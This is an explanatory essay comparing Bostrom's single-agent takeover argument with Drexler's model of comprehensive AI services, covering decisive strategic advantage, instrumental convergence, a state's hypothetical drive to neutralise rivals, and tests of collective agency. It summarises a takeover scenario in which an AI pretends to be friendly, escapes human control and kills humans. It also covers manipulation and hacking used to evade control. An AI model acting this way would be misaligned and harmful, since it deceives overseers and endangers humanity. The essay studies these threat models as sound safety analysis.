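# Can collections of AI services under human direction give a decisive strategic advantage?

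## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and where does the argument assume a single agent?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually use the term as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the best-known scenario, the holder is a single AI system that becomes far more capable than any person or organisation, pursues goals its makers did not intend, and overpowers everyone who might stop it.

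*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler's technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead describes the same capabilities as a large and growing set of services that perform tasks for people, including the task of developing new services. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. If advanced AI took that form, the people who direct the services might gain the decisive strategic advantage. Whether they could depends partly on what the definition of such an advantage requires of its holder, and on which steps of the classic argument require the holder to be a machine with its own aims.

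### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". An actor could have such an advantage without ever using it. An AI system that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would not have had one, because domination requires the dominator to survive. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the holder may also need to be safe from existing and future attacks. It also notes that the advantage depends on the circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

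Bostrom writes about two kinds of holder, a project and an agent, and his definition of a decisive strategic advantage fits either. Chapter 5, which contains the definition, is mostly about projects, meaning groups of people together with the AI they are building. Bostrom asks there whether "the leading project" will attain the advantage and how large the successful project will be, and he includes sections on monitoring and international collaboration, which are matters for governments. In a line quoted in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu 2022), a student dissertation, the front-runner makes its lead permanent by "disabling the competing projects". Chapter 5 also compares a human organisation and an AI that each hold the advantage, and Bostrom argues that the considerations likely to make the humans hold back would restrain the AI less. In chapter 6 he calls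 the holder "an agent".

Later users of the term have tended to leave out any mention of a project. The forum entry refers only to an agent. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reports a summary he has often heard of the original picture, in which "a single AI built by a single AI project" improves itself unaided until it has the advantage.

But the idea that humans could hold a decisive strategic advantage predates Bostrom's book. Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, described a state that launches an "AI Manhattan Project" to get sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years. The state then uses the AI to speed up its research so much that a lag of only months leaves rivals many generations behind in technology. Shulman thought a gap of that size was much more likely than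 any single new weapon to let the leading power safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

### Agents, tools and services

The word "agent" does a lot of work in this debate, and two other words stand beside it.

An agent pursues a goal by choosing its own actions and adjusting them as circumstances change. A robot vacuum cleaner is a very simple agent. It plans a route, goes around a chair that someone has moved, and returns to its dock to charge if the battery would run out before the floor is clean.

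A tool informs or carries out a person's choices and does not pursue goals of its own. The route planner in a car shows the driver three ways home, and the driver picks one.

An AI service performs a bounded task for a user or another system, regardless of how it is built. Drexler uses machine translation to show that a service's task can stay narrow while its ability grows. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of the world and still only translate text.

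"Agent" and "tool" describe whether a system has goals of its own, while "service" describes the work it does for someone. An agent can therefore provide a service, as the vacuum cleaner does. Drexler treats agents as one class of product that provides services.

### Singletons and superpowers

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted. It could also contain a great variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy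 does.

A decisive strategic advantage is a position that one actor holds against the others, and a singleton is the order that could follow if the actor used it. Either can exist without the other, because the holder might decline to take over, and a singleton could form without anyone having a lead, for instance if values gradually converged. Bostrom's essay already described how people could use such an advantage to form a singleton. A state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological advantage, uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to take enormous resources, and perhaps forms a singleton in doing so. He also explained why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. Other countries can overtake a badly run state, invade it, or take in the people who leave. No other countries would exist to do this to a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance might make it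 permanent.

*Superintelligence* breaks the capabilities needed for domination into six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, lists them with the use an AI would have for each:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategising: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support, encouraging people to act as it wants, and escaping human control.
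- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again escaping control.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance systems or space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning the money to pay for the rest.

As Drexler quotes the passage, an agent has a superpower in one of these areas only if its capabilities there "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". Bostrom concludes that "at most one agent can possess a particular superpower at any given time". If hacking ability could be added up, a group would need more than half of the total to exceed everyone else combined, and two groups cannot both have more than half. If four groups had 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, the strongest would have 40 against a combined 60, so none would have the superpower, even if all four were far better than any hacker alive today. Drexler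 uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, regardless of who else has it.

The condition applies to each superpower separately, so one agent could lead in hacking while another led in technology research. But Bostrom expects some skills to help an AI gain others. For example, an AI that is strong at AI research could build the social skills it lacks, which is why intelligence amplification tends to come first in his scenarios.

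### The classic argument, step by step

Different authors divide the argument differently, but most versions contain the following five steps.

1. Fast progress. AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good made the point in 1965, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

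2. A front-runner. One project reaches this stage before the others. When progress is fast enough, a small difference in starting dates becomes a large difference in capability, as in Shulman's case of the rivals who are only months behind.

3. A decisive lead. The front-runner's capabilities grow until they outweigh everyone else's combined in the areas that matter. Bostrom gives reasons to expect the lead to last long enough for this. In Wu's account of them, an AI avoids many of the inefficiencies of a large human organisation and has no disloyal employees to give its secrets away. A rival that did learn what the front-runner was doing would still need time to switch to the better method.

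4. Use of the lead. The AI turns its advantage into control. The usual reason for expecting this is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with a wide variety of final goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could still use money, to hire research assistants or to pay for more computing power.

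5. A bad outcome. The world now serves the holder's goals, and those goals are not ours. The orthogonality thesis supports this step. It holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so that a system does not become benevolent merely by becoming clever. People are then competitors for resources, or a source of interference.

*Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's takeover scenario, which describes how steps 1 to 4 might happen. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. Eventually it does most of the improving, an intelligence explosion follows, and the AI perhaps develops any superpowers it still lacked. It then prepares in secret by making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be friendly, and escaping human control if necessary. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.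 The holder of the advantage changes during this scenario, from the researchers' project at the beginning to the AI by the end of the secret preparation.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a teaching document from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reconstructs the argument as concluding only that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. Bales and colleagues likewise advise readers to treat such arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

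### Three claims inside the unified agent

The conclusion of the Karlsruhe reconstruction rests on three separate premises: that a superintelligence would have the means to control all resources on Earth, that its intelligence would not determine its goals, and that it would want resources whatever its goals were. Together, these premises describe a superintelligent system as a unified agent.

- One system: a single AI holds all the relevant capabilities.
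- Own goals: that AI has lasting goals of its own.
- Direction: that AI decides how the capabilities are used.

Any of these could be true without the others. One AI model might be able to write software, plan a campaign and persuade voters, but have no goal that lasts beyond the conversation. A scheduling system might direct thousands of other programs towards targets that its operators set each morning.

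Bales and colleagues note that instrumental convergence and orthogonality both assume AI systems will have goals, and they report two reasons from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to expect this. Developers might build systems with goals on purpose, because such systems would be good at complex real-world tasks. Training a system to do these tasks well might also produce goals that nobody intended. The argument does not require the AI to be conscious or to have humanlike beliefs and desires.

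The five steps depend on the three claims to different degrees. The table shows what each step requires when the AI itself holds the advantage.

| Step | One system | Own goals | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fast progress | No | No | No |
| 2. A front-runner | No | No | No |
| 3. A decisive lead | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Use of the lead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. A bad outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |

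Good described a single machine, but his argument requires only that machines do the work of designing better machines. A hundred separate programs that each did part of that work would meet that requirement. The front-runner in step 2 is a project, and a project can run any number of systems.

Step 3 is the first that relies on one of the claims, and only because the argument assumes that the AI itself holds the advantage. To outweigh the rest of civilisation, the AI must have the necessary capabilities itself. A project could meet the same condition with capabilities spread over many systems, provided it could use them together. Even when AIs hold the advantage, Bales and colleagues allow a looser version of the claim, in which a very large number of capable AIs cooperate and gain power through their numbers.

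Step 4 depends on the other two claims. A decisive strategic advantage is only an ability, so something must also have a motive to use it and decide to do so. Instrumental convergence supplies the motive, but only for a system with lasting goals. A program that stops once it has delivered a translation has little reason to protect itself or save money. Direction matters because the takeover scenario is a plan in which the AI chooses when to pretend and when to act. An AI with strong goals but no control over the hacking or the weapons research could not carry out that plan.

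Step 5 adds a claim about what the goals are. The orthogonality thesis is about the final goals of an intelligent system, and it bears on the fate of the world only if the advantage serves those goals. If people held the advantage and directed its use, the argument would concern their goals instead, and "not ours" would mean "not those of the rest of humanity".

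## How could a collection of AI services give its human directors a decisive advantage?

The classic argument begins with AI that speeds up its own improvement, which people usually picture as a single machine rewriting itself. Drexler starts with the research and development that improves AI. People do this work with the help of software, and it consists of many different tasks. He builds his model by asking what happens as AI takes over more and more of them.

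### Automating AI research one task at a time

His argument has two premises. The first is the hypothesis that as AI advances, people will be able to automate or speed up any human task, a little at a time. The second is that AI research consists of human tasks, apart from the parts that machines already do. It follows that advances in AI will automate and speed up AI research. The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, which someone can reject if they doubt that AI could ever have original ideas about network design. But they would also have to reject the possibility of a self-improving machine, which would need the same ideas.

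The tasks differ a good deal. Some people develop training algorithms, while others build benchmarks, search for better network architectures or design chips. Turning the results into products takes further work, such as asking clients what they want, building prototypes, and testing and monitoring the finished system. The tasks are loosely coupled, so each group can use the others' results without having their skills, and no single task requires a system that can do everything.

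Researchers had already automated parts of this work when Drexler wrote. He cites papers from 2017 in which machine-learning systems searched for better network architectures and better algorithms for adjusting a network during training. People still had to define what the systems should search through, and he expected that task to depend on human insight for some time.

A made-up example shows how partial automation can build on itself. Suppose a team takes 20 weeks to produce a better training method: 2 weeks to come up with the idea, 6 to code it, 10 to run and compare experiments, and 2 to decide whether the result is worth using. Tools that make the coding and experiments four times as fast cut the cycle to 8 weeks. The team then uses its new method to build better tools, which arrive after 8 weeks instead of 20. If those tools double the speed of the coding and experiments again, the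 next cycle takes 6 weeks. Thinking and judging now take up 4 of those 6 weeks, so any large further gain has to come from automating them too. Drexler calls this process "asymptotically recursive". Automation gets closer to covering everything, and progress per hour of human effort keeps rising, with no obvious limit.

The team in the example replaces one set of tools with another. No tool improves itself, and each can stay unchanged while people use it. For Drexler, self-driving cars show that this arrangement suits even systems that act in the world. Car makers collect driving experience from a whole fleet, train better software in one place, test it and send it out to the cars. With a fleet of a thousand cars, a developer gathers experience a thousand times as fast as a single car that modified itself based on its own trips, and the training cost per car is a thousandth as much.

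Drexler also argues that in the usual takeover story, an AI becomes good at improving algorithms before it becomes good at seizing power. Its developers would therefore have a strong AI researcher before they had a dangerous strategist, and they could use it for ordinary research tasks. Sealing the whole process inside one opaque, self-modifying system would make it harder to test, and Drexler sees no gain in speed to make up for this. His claim is about incentives, and he accepts that people do not always follow them. So many people want to build a general artificial agent that he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

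If he is right about the research process, an organisation with good enough research services could go through an intelligence explosion without building the agent in Bostrom's scenario.

### From many services to broad capability

Fast progress in AI research would not by itself give anyone the range of abilities needed to dominate the world. Drexler's model for that range is human organisations, which already do things that no individual could. A chemical company needs organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. The managers who coordinate their work need to know only a little of each field. Each group learns its trade separately, and all of them can learn at the same time, because knowing chemistry hardly helps anyone learn finance. He expects machines to specialise in the same way and for the same reason.

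His most striking evidence is a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. These "experts" all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. This division of labour let the researchers increase the model's capacity a thousandfold. The result supports the claim that specialisation is efficient. It is weaker evidence that specialists will come as separate products, because these were all parts of a single trained system.

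Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one large language model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he acknowledged that these models had significantly weakened, though not defeated, his case that one broad system would be harder to build than a set of narrower ones. The services model can still apply because it concerns the job people give a system, whatever else the system can do. In an essay on what he calls "open agencies", Drexler adds that large models of any level of ability could fill any or all of the roles in such an agency. A government could run copies of one model as planner, critic and engineer, each with different instructions, data and permissions.

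Services also use other services. A system that designs aircraft might use one specialized service to simulate airflow and another to estimate costs.

For this to work on a large scale, each task has to reach a service that can do it. Drexler suggests using vectors, the long lists of numbers with which neural networks already represent things. Similar things get similar vectors, so a system could give every service and every task a vector, then send each task to the service that matches it best. The most common measure of the match is cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both vectors to length 1, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. In two dimensions, a task at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 against a service at (1, 0) and 0.8 against a service at (0, 1), so it goes to the second service. Real systems use tens to thousands of dimensions. When there are many dimensions,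 two vectors picked at random almost always score close to 0, so a high score is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover parts of a space of possible tasks. A gap between the tiles is a task for which nobody has built a service yet. Such a task goes to a development service, which needs more time and a fuller description of what the client wants, and which then builds a new service to fill the gap. Drexler treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a collection that includes development services has that ability even if no single service can do everything. This is why he calls the services "comprehensive", a word he means to cover as much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". His examples range from language translation and theorem proving to computer hacking and military strategy, so the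 collection could cover the areas in Bostrom's list of superpowers.

### How people would direct a large project

Drexler argues that even a task as broad as curing cancer can be divided among services. He is responding to Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system given that task. The system might steal resources or kidnap people to use as test subjects, since nothing in its instructions ruled this out. Drexler notes that in cancer research, some people develop techniques and run experiments, others review competing proposals and allocate money, physicians treat patients, and regulators and legislatures oversee all of them. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all this as a single task for one system to learn. They would automate it piece by piece, and people could go on making the decisions.

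Drexler's clearest account of how the pieces fit together is in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from January 2026. He borrows the structure from institutions that already carry out ambitious projects, such as the ones that sent spacecraft to the Moon. There are four kinds of work:

1. Planning. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise one another's.
2. Choosing. People compare the plans and pick one, with advice from other AI systems that point out problems and trade-offs. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to want to keep this job.
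3. Execution. Specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, each with a defined scope, authority and budget.
4. Monitoring. Separate systems check the results, and people revise the plan, or even the aim, in response. Setting some systems to check others is also meant to make collusion between them difficult.

The same structure can appear inside a single service. Drexler describes a system for engineering design in which the top layer talks with the client and turns words and sketches into an informal description. A second layer turns that description into a technical specification. The core then repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, and it stores useful results for later projects. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

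Drexler accepts the instrumental convergence thesis for goals with no limit in time or scope, but he argues that a service well optimised for a bounded task would have no spare time to pursue power. Suppose a service must deliver a bridge design by Friday on a fixed amount of computing power. Any effort it spent on acquiring influence would make the design later or worse, so optimising the service for the task should reduce such effort. This argument holds only if developers set limits and training produces a system that sticks to them. Drexler also warns that services might interact in ways that produce unintended agent-like behaviour, and he asks for more research on when this would happen.

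Drexler nevertheless expects the drive for power to persist. The instrumental goals that would hinder a service would be "hotly pursued by human organizations" that use the services. A ministry or a company has open-ended aims, wants to go on existing and can nearly always use more money. Instrumental convergence, which the classic argument used to explain why a machine would try to take control, applies most naturally in Drexler's model to the machine's owners.

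### Why a supercapability is not yet a superpower

Even a comprehensive set of services would not make its owners dominant if everyone else had one too. Drexler discusses this in section 31 of his 2019 report, where he separates two ideas that Bostrom's word "superpower" tends to conflate.

Bostrom first writes that a full-blown superintelligence would greatly excel at hacking, strategy and the other tasks on his list, which makes a superpower sound like a property of the machine. Some pages later he adds a comparison with the rest of civilisation, so a superpower also depends on the situation. Drexler thinks any superintelligence would have supercapabilities, but that a superpower requires both a supercapability and a very unequal situation, which he writes "may or may not arise".

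Suppose a state has a service that finds 1,000 serious security flaws in software every month, while everyone else in the world together finds 50. By this crude measure, the state has a superpower in hacking. Two years later the service still finds 1,000 flaws a month, but other countries have built their own services, which together find 3,000. The state still has its supercapability, since its service finds twenty times as many flaws as the rest of the world once did. But it has lost its superpower, because the rest of the world now finds more flaws than it does.

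Whether a superpower ever emerges can therefore depend on factors such as how quickly rivals catch up, whether the leader sells access to its services, and whether governments share or restrict them. Drexler describes such outcomes as dependent on the path of events and "potentially subject to choice".

The distinction is often useful against the assumption that a superintelligent system would dominate the world just because it is superintelligent. It is no reason to worry less about people who are far ahead of everyone else, because a government that uses AI services can meet Bostrom's condition just as a machine can.

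Drexler writes in section 31.2 that developers who apply AI to AI research could improve it quickly and open a large gap between the first and second contenders in a development race. The leader might then be much stronger than everyone else in economic production, technology development, strategic planning, hacking or social manipulation, and such strengths "could then provide decisive strategic advantages". He refers to "AI-enabled capabilities" and does not mention services, but a contender in a development race is normally an organisation, and he bases his services model on automated AI research. He therefore grants that the owners of a collection of services could gain a decisive strategic advantage, though the passage is only two sentences long and he does not estimate how likely this is.

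### Centralisation and bad actors

Many independent groups were doing AI research in 2019, and Drexler's model is compatible with that continuing. But in Section 34 of his report, he expected automation to increase the advantages of having private tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If those tools also drove very fast progress, they could produce wide gaps between competing groups, "effectively centralizing strong capabilities in a leader". As in the example of the 20-week research cycle, a team that keeps its tools to itself can use them to build its next tools, while its rivals have to use older ones.

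Drexler's argument in section 33 against a single dominant AI system does little to rule out a dominant owner of many systems. He argues that the world's total AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any single system, because developers can run many copies of any design and train them for different purposes. He finds it hard to imagine more AI capability inside one confined system than outside it. This compares a single system with the world around it, whereas section 34 compares organisations with one another. One company could own ten thousand different systems, none with more than a tiny share of the world's capability, and still be far ahead of every other company.

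He thinks centralisation has drawbacks, but that keeping the strongest capabilities in one place could make them easier to control. Dividing complementary capabilities among several institutions could make each institution more transparent to the others and more dependent on them.

Drexler writes in section 14.5 that AI services are neutral in their possible uses, and that people can already use them to do deliberate harm. More advanced services could make bad actors more powerful in ways that nobody has yet imagined, although they could also help others detect and resist those actors. He writes that AI will allow people to deceive others on a much larger scale "in pursuit of profit and power", and he expects human-driven uses of this sort to be the leading concern. This overlaps with social manipulation, one of Bostrom's six superpowers.

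This fits the preface, where Drexler sums up his work as showing that problems about what AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable. The remaining question, he says, is "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities".

Drexler has spent less effort on that question than on the first. The Effective Altruism Forum's automatically generated summary of the essay *how and why to read drexler on ai* lists the future of economic concentration among the topics he leaves underexplored. The sections on centralisation and bad actors in the 2019 report take up only a few paragraphs of its roughly two hundred pages.

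### A state with five kinds of service

A hypothetical case can fill in some of what he leaves out. In it, a state's cabinet no longer wants to be deterred by its rivals' nuclear weapons. The state has AI services for research, design, production, intelligence analysis and planning, and a different ministry or company runs each kind.

The cabinet gives three planning services the same brief, with a budget and a six-year deadline. One proposes missile defences, another a network of sensors to track the rivals' submarines, and the third a programme of trade and diplomatic pressure. Other services look for flaws in all three plans. The cabinet picks the sensor network, partly because it would be useful even if the larger aim failed.

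The defence ministry then divides the work. A research service looks for better ways to pick out the sound of a submarine from the noise of the sea. After a few months the ministry finds that none of its services can model ocean currents accurately enough, so it asks a development service to build one that can. A design service generates thousands of possible sensors and simulates each within limits on cost, size and battery life. A production service schedules factories and orders parts. Meanwhile the intelligence-analysis service reads satellite images and intercepted messages, and estimates how close the rivals are to building anything similar. In the third year a monitoring service run by the state's auditors reports that the sensors keep failing in cold water, so the cabinet moves money from production back to design.

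The design service received a specification for a sensor. It did not need the cabinet's reasons for wanting one, and its job ended when the ministry accepted the design. The project kept its purpose for six years because the purpose was written into budgets and orders, and because ministers and officials continued to care about it.

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the cabinet would have to run many projects like the sensor network, in fields such as cyber operations, missile defence and industrial production, and get ahead of the rest of the world in enough of them. But the same services could work on many projects in parallel, and each advance in AI research would speed up all of them.

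The table sets out the functions that the AI performs in Bostrom's takeover scenario, and who or what performs them in this case.

| Function | Bostrom's scenario | The state with services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the final goal | The AI | The cabinet |
| Motive for gaining power | Instrumental convergence | Fear of rivals, ambition, institutional interests |
| Improving AI | The AI, by improving itself | Research and development services |
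| Making plans | The AI, in secret | Competing planning services |
| Choosing a plan | The AI | The cabinet, with advice |
| Inventing and designing technology | The AI | Research and design services |
| Money and production | The AI, through hacking and trade | Taxes, factories and production services |
| Knowledge of opponents | The AI | Spies, satellites and analysis services |
| Noticing and correcting mistakes | The AI | Monitoring services, auditors, the cabinet |
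| Deciding to use the advantage | The AI | The cabinet |

Services do most of the skilled work in the right-hand column. People supply the goal, the motive and the decisions. The classic argument had to explain these by attributing lasting goals to the AI itself.

In some ways the state is better placed than the AI. It already has an army, territory, laboratories and the legal power to tax, while an AI that began inside a laboratory would have to get all these without alarming anyone. The cabinet also doesn't need to escape human control, because it exercises that control itself. It can prepare in the open to some extent, because other countries are used to states spending money on defence.

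But people have to approve every important decision. Ministers may disagree, be unavailable or lose an election, and an official who objects to the plan can resign or leak it. A state that replaced most of its analysts, engineers and planners with services would have fewer people who could betray it, giving it some of the secrecy that Bostrom expects an AI to have. Manufacturing would limit both the state and an AI. With good enough services, designing a sensor might take a week, but building ten thousand of them and placing them at sea could take years.

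### How Drexler restated the model in 2023 and 2026

Four years after the report, Drexler reassessed it in light of large language models. He thought the general model had held up well, even though the technology was unlike anything he had expected. He also stressed that he meant his reframing to add to the older concern about dangerous agents, not replace it. In a world full of advanced services, he wrote, people could build such agents with relative ease. His essay on open agencies describes the threat in similar terms, including both dangerous agents that act on their own and ones "under human direction".

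By January 2026 he was describing intelligence as a resource. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that people are building a growing "implementation capacity", meaning the capacity to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems. He thinks it misleading to call this capacity "an AI" that might cooperate or rebel. AI speeds up every stage, and it can also speed up the expansion of the capacity itself. Treating intelligence as a resource brings the model closer to the ordinary language of strategy. States already compete over resources such as oil and steel, and an owner can use a resource against others even if the resource has no aims of its own.

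Drexler does not think the owners would be wise to try. The new part of his argument is about what they would gain. Countries fight over shares when the total is fixed, but AI might multiply the total a thousandfold. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares getting 50 per cent of the enlarged total with getting 90 per cent, and assumes that value grows with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same value.

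Suppose a bloc of countries has half of the world's resources today. If it cooperates and keeps its half while the total grows a thousandfold, it will have 1,000 times as much as now, which is worth ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units. If it seizes 90 per cent, it will have 1,800 times as much, which is worth about 7.5 units, only 0.6 more. Now suppose that cooperation is sure to work and that a failed attempt to seize the larger share would leave the bloc with what it has today. The attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is above 6.9/7.5, or about 92 per cent. If failure meant a ruinous war, the chance would have to be higher still. Drexler thinks that no country could have justified confidence in winning an AI race, since it cannot know how fast algorithms will advance or what its rivals have developed in secret.

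The calculation in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* depends heavily on treating value as logarithmic. That is a reasonable guess for food, housing and medicine, where the first units matter most. It fits less well for a leader who wants above all to be beyond anyone's reach, because the last rival matters to that leader as much as the first. The calculation also considers only a single large move, as Drexler points out in a note. A government that took a slightly larger share every year, at a small risk each time, might never face a single decision of that size.

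He also accepts that abundance doesn't reduce fear. A government content with its half might still seek the decisive advantage to keep anyone else from getting it first.

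## Does a collection of services under human direction count as one agent?

The cabinet in the hypothetical state relies on AI services for research, design and planning, but it has its own long-term purpose and decides what to do with the results. A defender of the classic argument can object that the state as a whole is a unified agent, since all three claims in that idea are true of it. The state holds the capabilities, has lasting goals and directs how the capabilities are used. On this view, Drexler has only moved the agent from the machine to a larger system of machines and people, which the rest of the world has just as much reason to fear.

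### A planner made of parts that do not plan

An example from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shows how this could happen even without the people. His report is about AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as research, engineering, strategy, hacking or persuasion.
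- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power.

The three properties don't have to belong to a single program. Carlsmith allows that an agentic planner may consist of many interacting systems, none of which does any agentic planning itself.

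In his example, a company wants to automate the long-term strategic planning of its chief executive. It builds four modules:

1. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
2. Another generates plans that the first module predicts will lead to high earnings.
3. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
4. A fourth breaks a plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to other systems.

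None of the four modules alone works toward making the company rich in a way the judges would accept, but together they do. Carlsmith points out that this is deliberate, since the company set out to build a strategic planner and used modules to do it.

The planner's goal depends largely on how the modules are combined. A state using the same planner could replace the earnings predictor with a module that estimates how many years its rivals would need to catch up. The second module would then generate plans for gaining a long lead, and the fourth would assign the work. If the state also removed the third module, nothing would check whether the plans were legal. The planner's goal would have changed without any module's own task becoming more ambitious. Whoever can rearrange the modules can change the goal, and at least at first, that would be a person.

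People could also do some of the modules' work themselves. Carlsmith thinks this might be a useful check, but only if their work meaningfully constrains what the whole system does. An official who receives 500 plans a day and signs them all would hardly constrain it. Carlsmith also finds it plausible that as AI systems get faster and more sophisticated, people will slow them down more and more, creating pressure to automate the remaining human tasks.

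He counts nations and corporations as "human" agents because people are a central part of them, but he adds that this does not make them harmless. By this rule, the state with AI services is a human agent. It might stop being one if the pressure to automate left its officials with little to decide.

### Why Drexler denies that services form a single agent

In section 6 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues against the assumption that any system of rational, highly capable AI agents can or must be treated as one agent. He considers this assumption common in informal discussions of AI safety.

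The usual starting point is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways must act as if it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 7, so the agent would choose it over a guaranteed outcome worth 6.

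Drexler replies that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A system meets them if it never does anything, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and so has no chance to be inconsistent. A superhuman translation service can be perfectly rational in this sense without having goals that extend beyond the end of its current task.

He also argues that rational parts need not make a rational whole, because there is no canonical way to combine the utilities of different agents. A standard voting paradox illustrates the difficulty. Three planning services rank missile defence (M), submarine sensors (S) and diplomacy (D) as follows:

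| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | M | S | D |
| B | S | D | M |
| C | D | M | S |

Each service ranks the options consistently, but if the services vote on two options at a time, M beats S, S beats D, and D beats M, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because it would have to make M worth more than S, S worth more than D, and D worth more than M.

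The services also do not have to cooperate. Drexler thinks a client benefits when one service proposes a plan and a competitor criticises it. Some services are fixed functions, which could not collude even if collusion would help them, because they cannot negotiate or adjust their behaviour to suit another agent's purpose. The client can also communicate with one service without including its competitor, and a model that treats all the services as a single agent omits this option.

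These arguments show that a collection of services need not be an agent, but Carlsmith's example shows that it can be one. Drexler agrees, writing in the same section that people could combine services to produce the behaviour of a single general agent.

But section 6 does not answer the objection about the state, because it leaves the client out of the collection. When the three services disagree, the cabinet chooses the sensor network, and every later budget and order follows from that choice. The state can pursue one aim consistently even though its advisers never agree. It may pursue that aim better because the cabinet has heard the criticisms.

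### A test based on behaviour

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test based only on behaviour. A group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. The test faces the same problem Drexler raised about the theorem, because anything can be described as maximising a constant utility. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently if the things around it behaved differently.

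Jørgensen and colleagues first apply the test to a common machine learning design called actor-critic. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's is to choose the action with the highest prediction, so neither has the reward itself as its objective. They prove that a model with a single agent that maximises the reward is nevertheless an accurate simplification of the pair. The earnings predictor and plan generator modules in the company example are related in much the same way.

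Their second example simulates five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens have preferences about pollution at home and worldwide, and each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as one agent. They compared the model's errors with those of a baseline that ignored the change in preferences.

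| Voting rule | How the country decides | Error compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report what each outcome is worth to them, and pay for the costs their votes impose on others | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 9.3% higher |

The countries behaved much like single agents under the first two rules, but not under the third, where the result depends on who happens to be drawn. The simulation is deliberately simple, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept, so we can learn little from it about any real government. The results suggest that agency is a matter of degree and depends on how a group makes decisions as well as on who belongs to it. A cabinet that sticks to a plan would pass the test more easily than a coalition whose policy depends on which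 minister spoke most recently.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that supports Drexler's point about fixed functions. They show that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each part keeps the same policy whatever policies the others adopt, provided that the simplified model keeps all the information on which the group acts. In the submarine project, a design service that always handles a given specification the same way will not change its approach when rivals change their strategy. The cabinet will notice the change and order a new specification. If all the services are fixed, the project's ability to adapt comes from the people. The theorem does not cover services that adjust to one another.

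### When a state or a firm is an agent

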